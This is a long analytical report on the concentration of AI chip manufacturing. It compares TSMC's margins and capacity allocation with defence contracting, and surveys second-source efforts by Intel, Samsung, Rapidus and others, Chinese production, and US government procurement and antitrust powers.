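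TSMC keeps a far larger share of its revenue as profit than any large weapons maker. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $46.7 billion, a gross margin of 66.4 per cent and an operating margin of 58.7 per cent, according to *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, and operating margin is the share left after research, sales and administration as well.

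The gross margin had been higher still in the previous quarter, at 67.7 per cent. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to larger shipments of 2 nm chips, which cost more to make while the process is new. Factories outside Taiwan also cost more to run, and TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, expects them to lower the gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in the next few years (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). Spreading production across several countries therefore costs TSMC only a small part of its profit.

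TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, so most of what outsiders know about price changes comes from the press. During the chip shortage of 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC would raise prices by about 10 per cent for its most advanced chips and about 20 per cent for older ones. In late 2025, Taiwanese media reported that prices for advanced nodes would rise by 3 to 10 per cent in 2026.

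Price rises of that size explain only part of TSMC's higher profit. Its gross margin was 59.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. A 10 per cent price rise with no change in costs would have lifted it to 63.2 per cent, which accounts for about half of the actual increase. The exchange rate also helped, because TSMC's revenue grew 41.2 per cent in US dollars but 50.9 per cent in Taiwan dollars, the currency in which it pays many of its costs. Its factories were also very full, which spreads fixed costs over more wafers. The investment bank UBS estimates that the 3 nm lines are running at about 108 per cent of their rated capacity in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻.

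### Could these margins pay for a second source?

On an 80 per cent learning curve, splitting an order equally between two suppliers raises costs by 25 per cent. The buyer can recover that increase only if a sole supplier's profit margin would have been more than 20 per cent of the price. The table compares this threshold with the margins of two large defence contractors and TSMC.

| | Margin as a share of price | Mark-up over cost |
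|---|---|---|
| Threshold for an equal split | 20% | 25% |
| Lockheed Martin, operating, 2024 | 9.9% | 11% |
| General Dynamics, operating, 2024 | 10.1% | 11% |
| TSMC, operating, third quarter of 2026 | 58.7% | 142% |
| TSMC, gross, third quarter of 2026 | 66.4% | 198% |

Lockheed Martin's margin was unusually low in 2024 because of about $2 billion in losses on classified programmes, but without them it would still have been under 13 per cent. Even if competition eliminated a contractor's entire 11 per cent profit mark-up, the Pentagon would recover less than half the cost of splitting the order. A second source for a weapon is therefore worth paying for only if it makes the first supplier more efficient or protects the Pentagon if that supplier fails.

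TSMC's margin appears wide enough that a rival with costs 2.4 times as high could charge the same prices and break even. An inexperienced foundry's costs might be about twice TSMC's, so inexperience alone should not make costs high enough to keep rivals out. Rivals are more likely to struggle to make equally good chips in large numbers and to persuade designers to redo and qualify their products. Samsung's experience supports this explanation, since the company already has leading-edge factories yet earns only a small share of foundry revenue.

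Cost could still deter a newcomer, because today's prices may not last. A company that starts building a factory now has to guess what TSMC will charge when the factory opens. TSMC could cut its prices substantially and remain profitable. It has little reason to do so while customers want more chips than it can make, but the shortage may be over by then.

Company-wide margins are also a crude measure of what TSMC earns on AI chips. It does not report separate margins for AI processors or CoWoS, and about a fifth of its wafer revenue comes from chips on nodes older than 7 nm, made partly on fully depreciated equipment. Some of the profit also has to pay for new factories. TSMC spent NT$443 billion on factories and equipment in the quarter, nearly half of the NT$920 billion in cash from its operations. Its reported costs include depreciation on plants it built years ago for less than a new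 rival would pay.

Defence margins, by contrast, understate how profitable contractors are. The Pentagon pays for most development and often for special tooling, and it makes payments while the work is under way. Contractors therefore have less of their own money at stake, and a profit of 10 per cent of sales can be a good return on it. This means the gap between the two industries' margins exaggerates the difference in market power. But accounting differences alone cannot explain the gap, since TSMC's costs would have to almost double before its operating margin fell to 20 per cent.

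### Who gets the scarce capacity

Despite its high prices, TSMC cannot make enough advanced chips to meet demand. Its chairman, C. C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC was adding factories while its customers kept raising their forecasts.

TSMC decides who gets capacity through long negotiations. Chip designers have to choose a node well before production, so TSMC can see their product plans several years ahead. It also talks to its customers' customers, mainly cloud companies, and sends teams to American data-centre sites to check that construction and power supplies are on schedule, as 张 reports. These checks help in a shortage, when a designer may ask for more wafers than it needs in the hope of getting enough.

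*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports, citing supply-chain sources, that TSMC's supply of 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS was tight in September 2026 and that Nvidia and Apple had the largest allocations. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had recently gained more 3 nm capacity. UBS expects Nvidia's share of 3 nm output to rise from 10 per cent in 2026 to 30 per cent in 2027, Broadcom's to rise from 10 to 16 per cent, and Apple's to fall sharply.

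For packaging, a few buyers dominate. The table gives Morgan Stanley's forecast of demand for CoWoS in thousands of wafers, as 华尔街见闻 reports it.

| Customer | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780 | about 1,200 |
| Broadcom | 300 | 484 |
| AMD, including Xilinx | 140 | 540 |
| Amazon | 88 | 126 |
| MediaTek | 40 | 180 |
| Marvell, GUC and Cisco | 36 | 130 |
| **Total** | **1,384** | **2,682** |

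The HHI for these buyers is about 3,800 in 2026, equivalent to 2.6 customers of equal size, and falls to about 2,900 in 2027 as AMD and MediaTek catch up. These figures are rough because the companies that place orders are not always the ones that use the chips (Broadcom and MediaTek both order Google's TPU), and because the forecast includes packaging by companies other than TSMC. Even so, AI chip production has a narrower range of independent buyers than "commercial demand" might suggest.

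Nvidia's 56 per cent share does not give it the Pentagon's bargaining power, because other designers would take any CoWoS wafers it gave up. Its size is more likely to get it early access than a low price.

Large chip designers can also secure capacity by paying in advance. Typically, the designer pays a deposit and commits to buying a set number of wafers, and the supplier reserves the capacity or builds more. The supplier deducts the deposit from later bills but may keep some of it if the designer buys less than promised. The supplier can then invest with less risk of an idle factory, and the designer can plan its sales.

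These deposits also make it harder to change suppliers. Suppose a designer has agreed to pay $20,000 per wafer and loses $4,000 for each wafer it does not take. A rival foundry has to charge less than $16,000 to win the order, and lower still to offset the cost of a new layout. The economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in 1987 that a seller and its customer can use such penalties to keep out a more efficient competitor. The terms of TSMC's agreements are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how large this effect is.

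Smaller designers are the most likely to go without capacity, because they have less cash for deposits and less influence over what TSMC builds. 华尔街见闻 reports that designers have to negotiate for CoWoS capacity more than a year ahead, which is difficult for a company that does not yet know whether its chip will sell. The shortage has also spread beyond the leading edge. Chen (2026) reported in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* that by July 2026 foundries making older kinds of chip and independent packaging firms were raising their prices, and some designers had orders they could not fill. TSMC is converting some 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips, which may leave less capacity for designers that stay on 5 nm.

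TSMC does not currently seem to be restricting output to raise its profits, as a monopolist can. It plans to spend a record $60–64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, and Wei said it did not want to leave business to others. It used to stop adding capacity to a node once it reached its target, but it is now building several more 3 nm factories. One that it announced in October 2026 should start production in the first half of 2028. AI chip production has little more surge capacity than munitions production because TSMC's customers use almost everything it can build. Munitions makers lacked spare lines because the Pentagon ordered too little to keep them open.

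### When losing an input matters more than its price

Akimitsu argues that interrupted supply is a greater danger than high prices when an input is a small part of a product's cost. If the input accounts for a share *θ* of unit cost, a 1 per cent rise in its price raises the product's cost by *θ* per cent. Akimitsu's main example is gallium. China, which produces nearly all of it, banned exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. Even a large increase hardly affects what a chip costs, because gallium is a negligible part of that cost. But a manufacturer that cannot get any gallium cannot make the chips that need it.

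Akimitsu applies the argument to minerals. It also applies to packaging, though less strongly because packaging costs more. Suppose an accelerator sells for $30,000 and costs $6,000 to make, including $1,000 for packaging. If the price of packaging doubles, the designer's profit falls from $24,000 to $23,000. If the designer cannot get packaging, it loses all $24,000, and the processor and memory it has already bought are useless until it can get them packaged.

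A 2016 study by the economists Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat, which Akimitsu cites, provides some direct evidence that lost supply does this kind of damage. It looked at companies whose suppliers had suffered natural disasters. These companies lost a great deal of business, mainly when the supplier made something specialised that they could not easily buy elsewhere. Rocket motors fit that description as well as CoWoS does. A motor is a small part of the cost of most missiles, but the missile cannot fly without it.

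The shortage of capacity makes TSMC's prices matter even less to the final buyer. The number of accelerators depends on how many TSMC can make, but their price depends mainly on what cloud companies will pay. If TSMC charged less, Nvidia would probably keep most of the difference, and if it charges more, most of the increase comes out of Nvidia's profit. A higher wafer price reduces a designer's profit on a sale, but without the wafer they lose the sale altogether, which may be why designers tolerate TSMC's margins and pay deposits on top.

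## Attempts to build a second source for AI chips

Designers that cannot get enough wafers or packaging from TSMC have started to look elsewhere, and governments are helping to pay for new factories. But much of the new capacity belongs to TSMC, and a second source has to be a different company. TSMC's factories in Arizona are a second site, which could keep running if an earthquake or a war stopped production in Taiwan, but TSMC would still set the prices, allocate the wafers and develop the next node.

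### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020 for its first advanced American factory, then a $12 billion project, and has since raised the planned total to $265 billion. The plans cover six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, and in July 2026 the company added at least four more plants. The table shows progress as of early December 2026. Most of the dates come from *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026), the equipment installation dates from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), and the packaging date from *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026).

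| Plant | Process | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| First factory | 4 nm | High-volume production since late 2024 |
| Second factory | 3 nm | Equipment arriving from late 2026, volume production planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third factory | 2 nm and A16 (the node after 2 nm) | Equipment due in September 2027, volume production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth factory | 2 nm and A16 | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
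| Fifth factory | Newer than A16, not specified | Construction began on 4 December 2026, no production date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction, opening planned by 2029 |

Only the first of TSMC's Arizona factories makes chips. Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from it in 2026 for iPhones, iPads and watches. The factory also makes Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which were entering volume production there in October 2025 (Marquez, 2025, *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers*).

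Constructing a chip factory takes less time than bringing it into production. TSMC finished the structure of its second Arizona factory in 2025, but it still has to install the equipment and get the line to produce working chips consistently. Customers then have to qualify their designs on it. TSMC began making 3 nm chips in volume in Taiwan at the end of 2022, so Arizona will be almost five years behind at that node.

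All the Blackwell processors made in Arizona were still going to Taiwan for packaging in July 2026, as James (2026) reported in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. Saleem (2026), citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, reports the same of Nvidia's newer GB300 in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*. Foxconn builds servers around the GB300 in Houston, so a processor can be made in Arizona and installed in Texas but still cross the Pacific twice. If TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan closed, the Arizona factory could keep making wafers, but Nvidia would have no quick way to turn them into accelerators.

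TSMC is also building 13 chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The announced Arizona factories will have around 30 per cent of the company's capacity at 2 nm and newer nodes once they are all complete, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. TSMC has given no date for completing them, and its chairman, C. C. Wei, told analysts that the schedule would depend on the market.

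### Intel's outside customers

Intel is the only American company developing leading-edge processes. On 18 November 2026 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told a conference in Texas that Intel had "just signed the first customer" for its 18A process. According to *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026), the customer will use 18A-P, an improved version that entered risk production in June. In risk production a manufacturer makes small batches to prove that a process works. Intel has not disclosed the customer's name, the size of the order or the revenue it expects (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Reports have linked Apple to 18A-P, but neither company has confirmed a deal.

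Intel also has not explained in what sense this customer is the first. The Japanese chip designer Socionext said in August that it would develop chips on 18A-P. In 2024, Intel announced that Microsoft and Amazon would each have a chip made on 18A. If Tan's description is accurate, neither the Microsoft nor the Amazon announcement had led to a firm production order more than two years later.

Tan also said that 18A's yield was "now at 70%", without saying which measure of yield he meant. The size of the chip matters a great deal here. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of chips without any is:

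yield = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the chip's area and *D* the average number of defects per unit of area. Suppose that 70 per cent of laptop processors measuring 1 cm² work. That implies about 0.36 defects per cm². On the same wafers, only 6 per cent of chips measuring 8 cm², close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, would be free of defects. Designers of large chips include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones, so more than 6 per cent would be usable. Even so, a process that is ready for laptops may be far from ready for AI accelerators.

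Intel has more to gain from 14A, the node after 18A. TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026) covers a research note by the investment bank Piper Sandler, which lists those eight companies as evaluating the process. None of them has announced a commitment, and an evaluation may involve only studying Intel's design rules and making a test chip. Piper Sandler thinks Intel needs a large "anchor" customer by early 2027 to be ready to raise production in 2028, though Intel plans only to begin risk production of 14A that year.

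Intel wants to secure an outside customer for its 14A process before it buys the production equipment. Piper Sandler estimates that equipping a factory to process 20,000 wafers a month on 14A would cost about $10 billion. Over five years, that comes to $8,300 per wafer if the factory is full and $16,700 if it is half full, before any materials or wages. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has warned that developing 14A or any later node may not make economic sense without a significant outside customer. GlobalFoundries gave much the same reason for ending development of its 7 nm process.

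### Subsidies and the government's share of Intel

Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the US government awarded grants of up to $7.9 billion to Intel, $6.6 billion to TSMC and $4.7 billion to Samsung for factories in the United States. The programme was meant to bring production to America, so it paid for a second site for TSMC, the market leader, as well as for its rivals' factories. Companies can also claim a tax credit, which Congress raised in 2025 to 35 per cent of the cost of a factory. To qualify for the credit, companies had to begin construction by the end of 2026, which may have influenced the date of TSMC's latest groundbreaking.

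In August 2025 the government turned most of its support for Intel into shares. It paid $8.9 billion for 9.9 per cent of the company, using $5.7 billion in grants it had awarded but not yet paid and $3.2 billion from the programme for secure military chips. Intel got little money beyond what it had already been promised, but it got the cash sooner and without having to meet construction milestones.

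The government also received the right to buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority ownership of its factories. Such a purchase would dilute the other shareholders, so the right discourages Intel from selling the business as IBM did, but not from keeping the factories and abandoning 14A.

As a shareholder, the government can help Intel survive until customers arrive, but it buys too few advanced chips to be the anchor customer. Private investment does not guarantee orders either. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares and develop products with it, but did not commit to having its accelerators made in Intel's factories.

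### Samsung, Rapidus and Terafab

Samsung already makes leading-edge chips for other companies, so it is closer than Intel to being a working second source. But Samsung's share of foundry revenue fell from about 11 per cent in early 2024 to 5.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, partly because TSMC's growth in AI chips enlarged the whole market.

Samsung's most important recent contract is a $16.5 billion deal with Tesla, signed in July 2025 and running to the end of 2033. Samsung will make Tesla's AI6 chip at a new factory in Taylor, Texas, which it had been slow to equip because it lacked customers. The contract averages about $2 billion a year, which is enough to give the factory work but equals only four days of TSMC's revenue.

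Tesla also plans to have both Samsung and TSMC make the preceding chip, AI5. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2025 that there would be two slightly different versions because each foundry turns a design into a physical layout differently. This is full dual sourcing, in which Tesla pays for two layouts so that either supplier can fill its orders. AI5 is mainly for cars and robots, and no designer has announced the same arrangement for a frontier AI accelerator.

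Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government money, uses a 2 nm process developed with IBM. It made its first prototype transistors in 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. Japan's own logic chipmakers had stopped at around 40 nm. Foundries rarely skip even one node, so a jump this large has almost no precedent in the industry. Rapidus also has no older factories to provide income while it learns to make the chips.

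Musk's Terafab is at an earlier stage. Focus Taiwan describes it as a project to build factories that would supply Tesla's vehicles and robots and SpaceX's spacecraft. SemiWiki quotes Wei as replying that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. Wei has an interest in discouraging a competitor, but TSMC needed more than four years after announcing its Arizona factory to reach volume production there, using a process it already knew. SpaceX shows that an outsider can break into a concentrated industry, though it had NASA as a customer for a service that older rockets already provided. Terafab's first customers would be Musk's own companies, which would help fill its factories, but other chip designers would gain a second source only if Terafab also sold to them.

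| Project | Commitments from customers | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 18A-P | Socionext and one unnamed company | Risk production since June 2026 |
| Intel 14A | None, though eight companies are evaluating it, according to Piper Sandler | Risk production planned for 2028 |
| Samsung in Texas | Tesla, $16.5 billion to 2033 | AI6 not yet in volume production |
| Rapidus | Development agreements with small designers such as Tenstorrent | Prototypes, with volume production planned for 2027 |
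| Terafab | Musk's own companies | Not yet built |

### How EMIB-T differs from CoWoS-L

Efforts to build a second source have moved further in packaging. Intel's EMIB and TSMC's CoWoS-L both join chips with small silicon bridges. CoWoS-L puts the bridges inside an interposer, a layer between the chips and the base, or substrate. EMIB omits the interposer and sets each bridge into a cavity in the substrate, with the chips directly on top, so the very fine wiring exists only where two chips meet.

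Leaving out the interposer should make EMIB cheaper, but the remaining connections have to run through the substrate, and 蘇 cites TrendForce's view that the density of the substrate's wiring limits performance. In the original EMIB, power for the part of the chip above the bridge also has to go around the bridge. EMIB-T adds through-silicon vias, vertical connections through the bridge that give power and signals a shorter path. This matters most for accelerators with the newest HBM, which need a lot of both.

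EMIB may also suit very large packages better. TSMC builds its interposers on round wafers, and only a few large rectangles fit on each one, whereas EMIB's substrates come in rectangular panels. TSMC is developing its own panel-based method, CoPoS, and expects to start mass production in the next few years.

TrendForce expects Google to adopt EMIB-T in 2027 and reports that Amazon is testing EMIB. On the day of Tan's announcement, Microsoft said it would use EMIB for chips it designs for its Azure cloud, under a wider long-term agreement that also covers Intel's server processors. The companies did not disclose which chip would use EMIB, when production would start or the price.

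These customers are adding another packaging method, but there is little sign that they are abandoning TSMC's. TrendForce expects Amazon and Microsoft to start using TSMC's CoWoS-L in 2027 and forecasts that it will remain the main packaging method through 2028. That forecast came two months before Microsoft's announcement, but the announcement gives little reason to revise it because it covers only one chip, whose production volume is unknown.

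The main reasons TrendForce gives are CoWoS-L's maturity and yield. Yield matters more than the price of packaging suggests, because when packaging fails, the designer can also lose the processor and memory inside. If an accelerator has $5,000 of chips and $1,000 of packaging, each working unit costs $6,122 at TSMC's yield of 98 per cent. A rival with a 90 per cent yield would have to charge about $510 for packaging, roughly half TSMC's price, to match that. During a shortage, a designer might still accept the lower yield, because the finished accelerator sells for several times what it costs to make.

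### Why TSMC welcomes the competition

When an analyst asked Wei in July 2026 about the threat from EMIB-T, he said that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" and that the company welcomed the alternative. His reason was that wafers make up most of TSMC's business, and a designer that cannot get its processors packaged will not order more of them. Every accelerator that Intel packages with a TSMC processor inside therefore adds to TSMC's sales.

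TSMC has passed work to outside packaging firms for the same reason. In June 2026 it signed a ten-year agreement with the American company Amkor to expand advanced packaging and testing in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). A month later Nvidia agreed to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance for American capacity, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*. When Amkor broke ground on its Arizona plant in October 2025, it expected to begin production there in early 2028, up to about a year before TSMC's own packaging plant opens nearby.

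How much independence this gives designers depends on whose technology Amkor uses. If Amkor is a subcontractor, packaging chips by TSMC's methods and under its direction, designers gain capacity and an American location but still need TSMC's cooperation. Nvidia's payment suggests a more independent arrangement, since it reserves capacity directly from Amkor.

Intel is a clearer second source for packaging, because it owns both the technology and the plants. But a Google TPU packaged by Intel still needs a processor made by TSMC, so Intel would soon run out of processors to package if TSMC stopped shipping wafers.

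### China's separate supply chain

American export controls forced China to build a second supply chain for AI chips. The controls cut Huawei off from TSMC in September 2020, and Chinese companies have never been able to buy EUV machines. Huawei turned to SMIC, which prints its finest patterns with older lithography machines by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the others, so SMIC gets fewer wafers from each machine and fewer working chips from each wafer.

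Hart (2026), in *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race*, puts SMIC's best stable process one or two generations behind TSMC. That seems to understate the gap, because the process, N+2, is roughly equivalent to 7 nm, and TSMC has since introduced 5, 3 and 2 nm.

Public figures on volume and yield are scarce and out of date. In June 2025 a senior US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months earlier the Financial Times had reported that close to 40 per cent of Huawei's latest AI processors worked, twice the share a year earlier. SMIC has probably improved since then, but it still has no EUV machines.

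The Chinese supply chain also still relied on foreign components in 2025. When the analysis firm TechInsights took apart samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C, it found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained the processors through an intermediary before TSMC stopped the shipments. Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei supplied about 6 per cent of AI chips that year therefore probably overstates what Chinese factories could have made alone. Memory may now limit production as much as processors do, because the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024 and Chinese memory makers were still learning to produce it.

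Huawei replaced TSMC with SMIC, so it still depends on one foundry for its best chips. Huawei cannot switch to TSMC, as AMD could when it left GlobalFoundries. This guaranteed demand lets SMIC keep developing new processes even though its chips are worse and cost more to make. American designers could give Intel the same security only by accepting worse chips than competitors that stayed with TSMC.

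### Is packaging easier to diversify than fabrication?

So far, several large AI chip designers have chosen or are testing packaging technology from a TSMC rival, and Nvidia has put down $1.5 billion for packaging capacity outside TSMC. But none of the large designers has publicly committed to having Intel or Samsung fabricate a frontier accelerator.

One reason is that a rival can build a useful amount of packaging capacity for a fraction of what it would have to spend on chipmaking. TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, with 70 to 80 per cent ($42–51 billion) going to advanced chipmaking and 10 to 20 per cent ($6–13 billion) going to packaging, testing, photomasks and some smaller items combined.

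Switching packaging also takes less redesign than switching foundry. A designer moving to EMIB-T has to rearrange the connections on the underside of its chips and test the new package, but it can keep the layout of the billions of transistors, which it would have to redo for another foundry. Wei told analysts that changing foundry was not like buying milk from a different shop, and that getting from test chips to full production took about five years. Intel also has experience in packaging, having sold products with EMIB since 2017. And TSMC gains when a rival succeeds in packaging, whereas it loses wafer sales when fabrication orders go to Intel or Samsung.

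Starting with packaging reduces dependence on TSMC only at the step where it is short of capacity today. As EMIB-T and Amkor relieve that shortage, designers will be able to use more TSMC wafers, which could strengthen the company's hold on fabrication.

### Whether the orders would outlast the shortage

Many of the new orders exist because TSMC is full. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, July 2026) describes demand spilling over into other foundries and packaging firms. Such orders can disappear quickly. Suppose designers want 130 units of capacity, TSMC can supply 100 and a rival gets the other 30. If demand then falls by 20 per cent, to 104, and designers fill TSMC's lines first, the rival's orders drop from 30 to 4, a fall of 87 per cent. If the designers had agreed to divide their orders in fixed proportions, the rival would have lost only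 20 per cent.

Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he was not sure whether there would be a dip before then. He also said that customers' forecasts are individually honest but add up to more than the true demand. Intel's 14A will not reach volume production before 2028, so it could arrive just as TSMC's new factories end the shortage. The rockets that Boeing and Lockheed Martin developed for the commercial satellite boom similarly arrived too late to benefit from it.

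Some reasons for using another supplier would remain if demand for chips fell. Piper Sandler's note gives three: Intel's technology appears to be improving, TSMC's capacity is tight, and customers want options outside Taiwan. Of these, only the tight capacity would end in a slump. Designers may also want a rival to TSMC to improve their negotiating position, especially since TSMC has become more open about its bargaining power, according to supply-chain sources in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026). But in a slump TSMC could offer lower prices and immediate capacity, and a designer would have to turn those down to keep the second supplier going.

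Redesign costs would keep some orders with second sources for a while. Once Google has designed a TPU for EMIB-T, moving it back to CoWoS-L would take time and money, so Intel should keep the work for as long as Google makes that chip. But Nvidia and its competitors bring out new accelerators every year or two, and each one is a chance to return to TSMC. The commitments most likely to last are those that would be expensive to break, such as Tesla's contract with Samsung and Nvidia's advance payment to Amkor, whereas the companies evaluating 14A can withdraw at almost no cost.

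## What governments can do about each kind of supplier

Chip designers may drop a second supplier once TSMC has spare capacity, but a government can keep paying for one as insurance against war or disaster. What else a government can do depends on whether the supplier is subject to its laws and how much the government buys from it. The US government has far more power over Lockheed Martin than over TSMC or ASML, yet it has seldom used that power to create new weapons makers.

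### Reviewing defence mergers

The US government can block a weapons maker's mergers, set conditions in its contracts, acquire rights to its technical data, require it to fill military orders first, and invest in the company or a competitor.

Companies must report any merger above a certain size, $111.4 million in 2023, to the Justice Department and the FTC, and usually have to wait 30 days before completing it. The Pentagon comments as a customer, often with two weeks or less to prepare, and the two antitrust agencies decide. According to GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2023), the Pentagon assessed about 40 of the industry's roughly 400 mergers a year in the 2018 to 2022 financial years. Of the 198 it assessed, 180 went ahead unchallenged. The antitrust agencies blocked 3 and allowed 6 after a settlement or the sale of some divisions. The other 9 were still under review or had ended in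 another way, such as the companies abandoning the merger.

Most mergers do little harm to competition, so an approval rate of 91 per cent does not prove that the agencies were lax. They opened a second, longer investigation into 9 per cent of the mergers the Pentagon assessed, compared with about 2 per cent of all reported American mergers in 2021.

GAO was more concerned about the mergers that the Pentagon never examined. The auditors found at least 17 above the reporting threshold and 13 below it, including the $36 million sale of a company whose computing equipment was used in several weapons programmes. The Pentagon's merger office had two or three staff, who could not calculate the HHI because they lacked complete market-share data. Confidentiality law generally stopped the antitrust agencies from sharing their data. The Pentagon also rarely checked afterwards whether a merger had done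 the harm it feared. By April 2025 it had not fully carried out any of GAO's four recommendations, and its own study had found the merger office too small for its work.

### Contracts, technical data and priority orders

A second company can build an existing weapon much sooner if it has the original drawings. The Department of Defense explained in its 2022 report that its right to share them depends mainly on who paid for the design. The government can usually give the drawings to a competitor if it paid, but usually not if the contractor did. Under the rules, some research counts as the contractor's own spending even though the government later reimburses it.

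Data-rights rules apply to each component separately, so one privately developed part can leave a gap in an otherwise complete set of drawings. Officials call this "Swiss cheese" data rights. The Pentagon may not demand more than the standard rights as a condition of a contract, so it has to negotiate for any additional rights, preferably while several companies are still bidding. It can also have weapons designed in modules with published interfaces, so that another company can replace one module without seeing the designs of the rest.

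The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress has to renew from time to time, lets the government place priority military orders, which a company must fill before its other work. The act also lets the government pay to expand production of scarce goods. The government can buy shares in a supplier too, as it agreed to do with L3Harris's missile business.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, head of what the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, ordered an overhaul of how the military buys weapons. Inside Government Contracts' *From DAS to WAS* (2025) describes a new "two-to-production" standard, which requires at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a programme unless officials waive it. Hegseth also wanted companies to separate design from manufacturing, so that other firms could build a weapon in an emergency. The Department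 of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* aims to get "more companies building military equipment". Steptoe's *The Pentagon Is Overhauling the Defense Acquisitions Process* reports that the department also wants broader rights over critical software.

If officials enforced it, the two-source standard would reverse the usual practice of buying each weapon from one company. But the waiver matters a lot, because splitting an order raises the cost of each weapon before any gain from competition, and a programme manager with a fixed budget would have to buy fewer. That manager also pays for the second source now, while much of the benefit goes to later programmes or appears only in a war. Hegseth's plan to group related programmes under a single executive could help, because one person would see both the cost and the later benefit. Crowell & Moring's *Highlighting Key Takeaways from the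 Pentagon Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives a two-year deadline for moving every programme to this arrangement.

Some changes in 2026 went the other way. In August the deputy secretary, Stephen Feinberg, ordered software that would automate the Pentagon's access to contractors' financial systems (Jamison, 2026, *Pentagon Memo Seeks Access to Contractor Financial Systems*). Better cost data would help the Pentagon negotiate with a sole supplier, but a commercial company with other customers may refuse to share it. *Three Initiatives Causing Industry New Concerns About DoD Acquisition Reforms* (Miller, 2026) reports that contractors and procurement experts worried that three Pentagon messages since May, which added to the rules contractors must follow, would discourage companies from entering or staying in the industry.

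*Durable Defense* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that reforms of this kind are unlikely to last because the Pentagon's internal incentives have favoured continuity over experiment. It is too early to tell whether the 2025 reforms will add suppliers, since a company that began work on a missile motor in November 2025 would probably still be qualifying it.

### Why these powers have seldom added suppliers

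Most of the government's powers apply to companies that already exist. Merger review can stop two rivals from merging, as it did with Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman in 1998, but it cannot create a new competitor. Data rights give a newcomer the drawings but not a factory or orders. A priority order goes to a company that can already make the product, and that company gains more experience by filling it.

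Governments have added suppliers by spending, above all by promising to buy. NASA's orders helped create SpaceX, and the Space Force keeps other launch companies in business by reserving missions for them. But in its 2022 report, the Department of Defense defended many sole-source contracts by arguing that the programmes had passed the stage at which competition was "economically viable".

### The same powers over TSMC and ASML

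| Power | American weapons maker | TSMC | ASML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger review | Can stop two suppliers combining | Little to review, because TSMC grows by building | Can review purchases of American companies |
| Contract terms | Strong, as the main customer | Weak, since the Pentagon buys under 1 per cent of chips | Very weak, since chipmakers buy the machines |
| Technical data | Rights to designs the government paid for | No similar claim to TSMC's processes | No similar claim to ASML's designs |
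| Priority orders | Apply | Apply in Arizona but not in Taiwan | Apply to American subsidiaries but not in the Netherlands |
| Investment | Grants, loans and shares | Subsidies for American factories | Possible support for suppliers or a rival |
| Export controls | Can stop foreign sales | Can stop sales that rely on American tools | Can stop sales that rely on American parts |

American competition law covers conduct abroad that has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce. Akimitsu argues that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated steps in AI chip production because they are in foreign or state hands, but for foreign companies this is legally wrong. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing memory prices and agreed to fines of $300 million and $185 million. Micron avoided prosecution by cooperating.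 In 2012 an American court fined the Taiwanese screen maker AU Optronics $500 million and sentenced two of its executives to prison.

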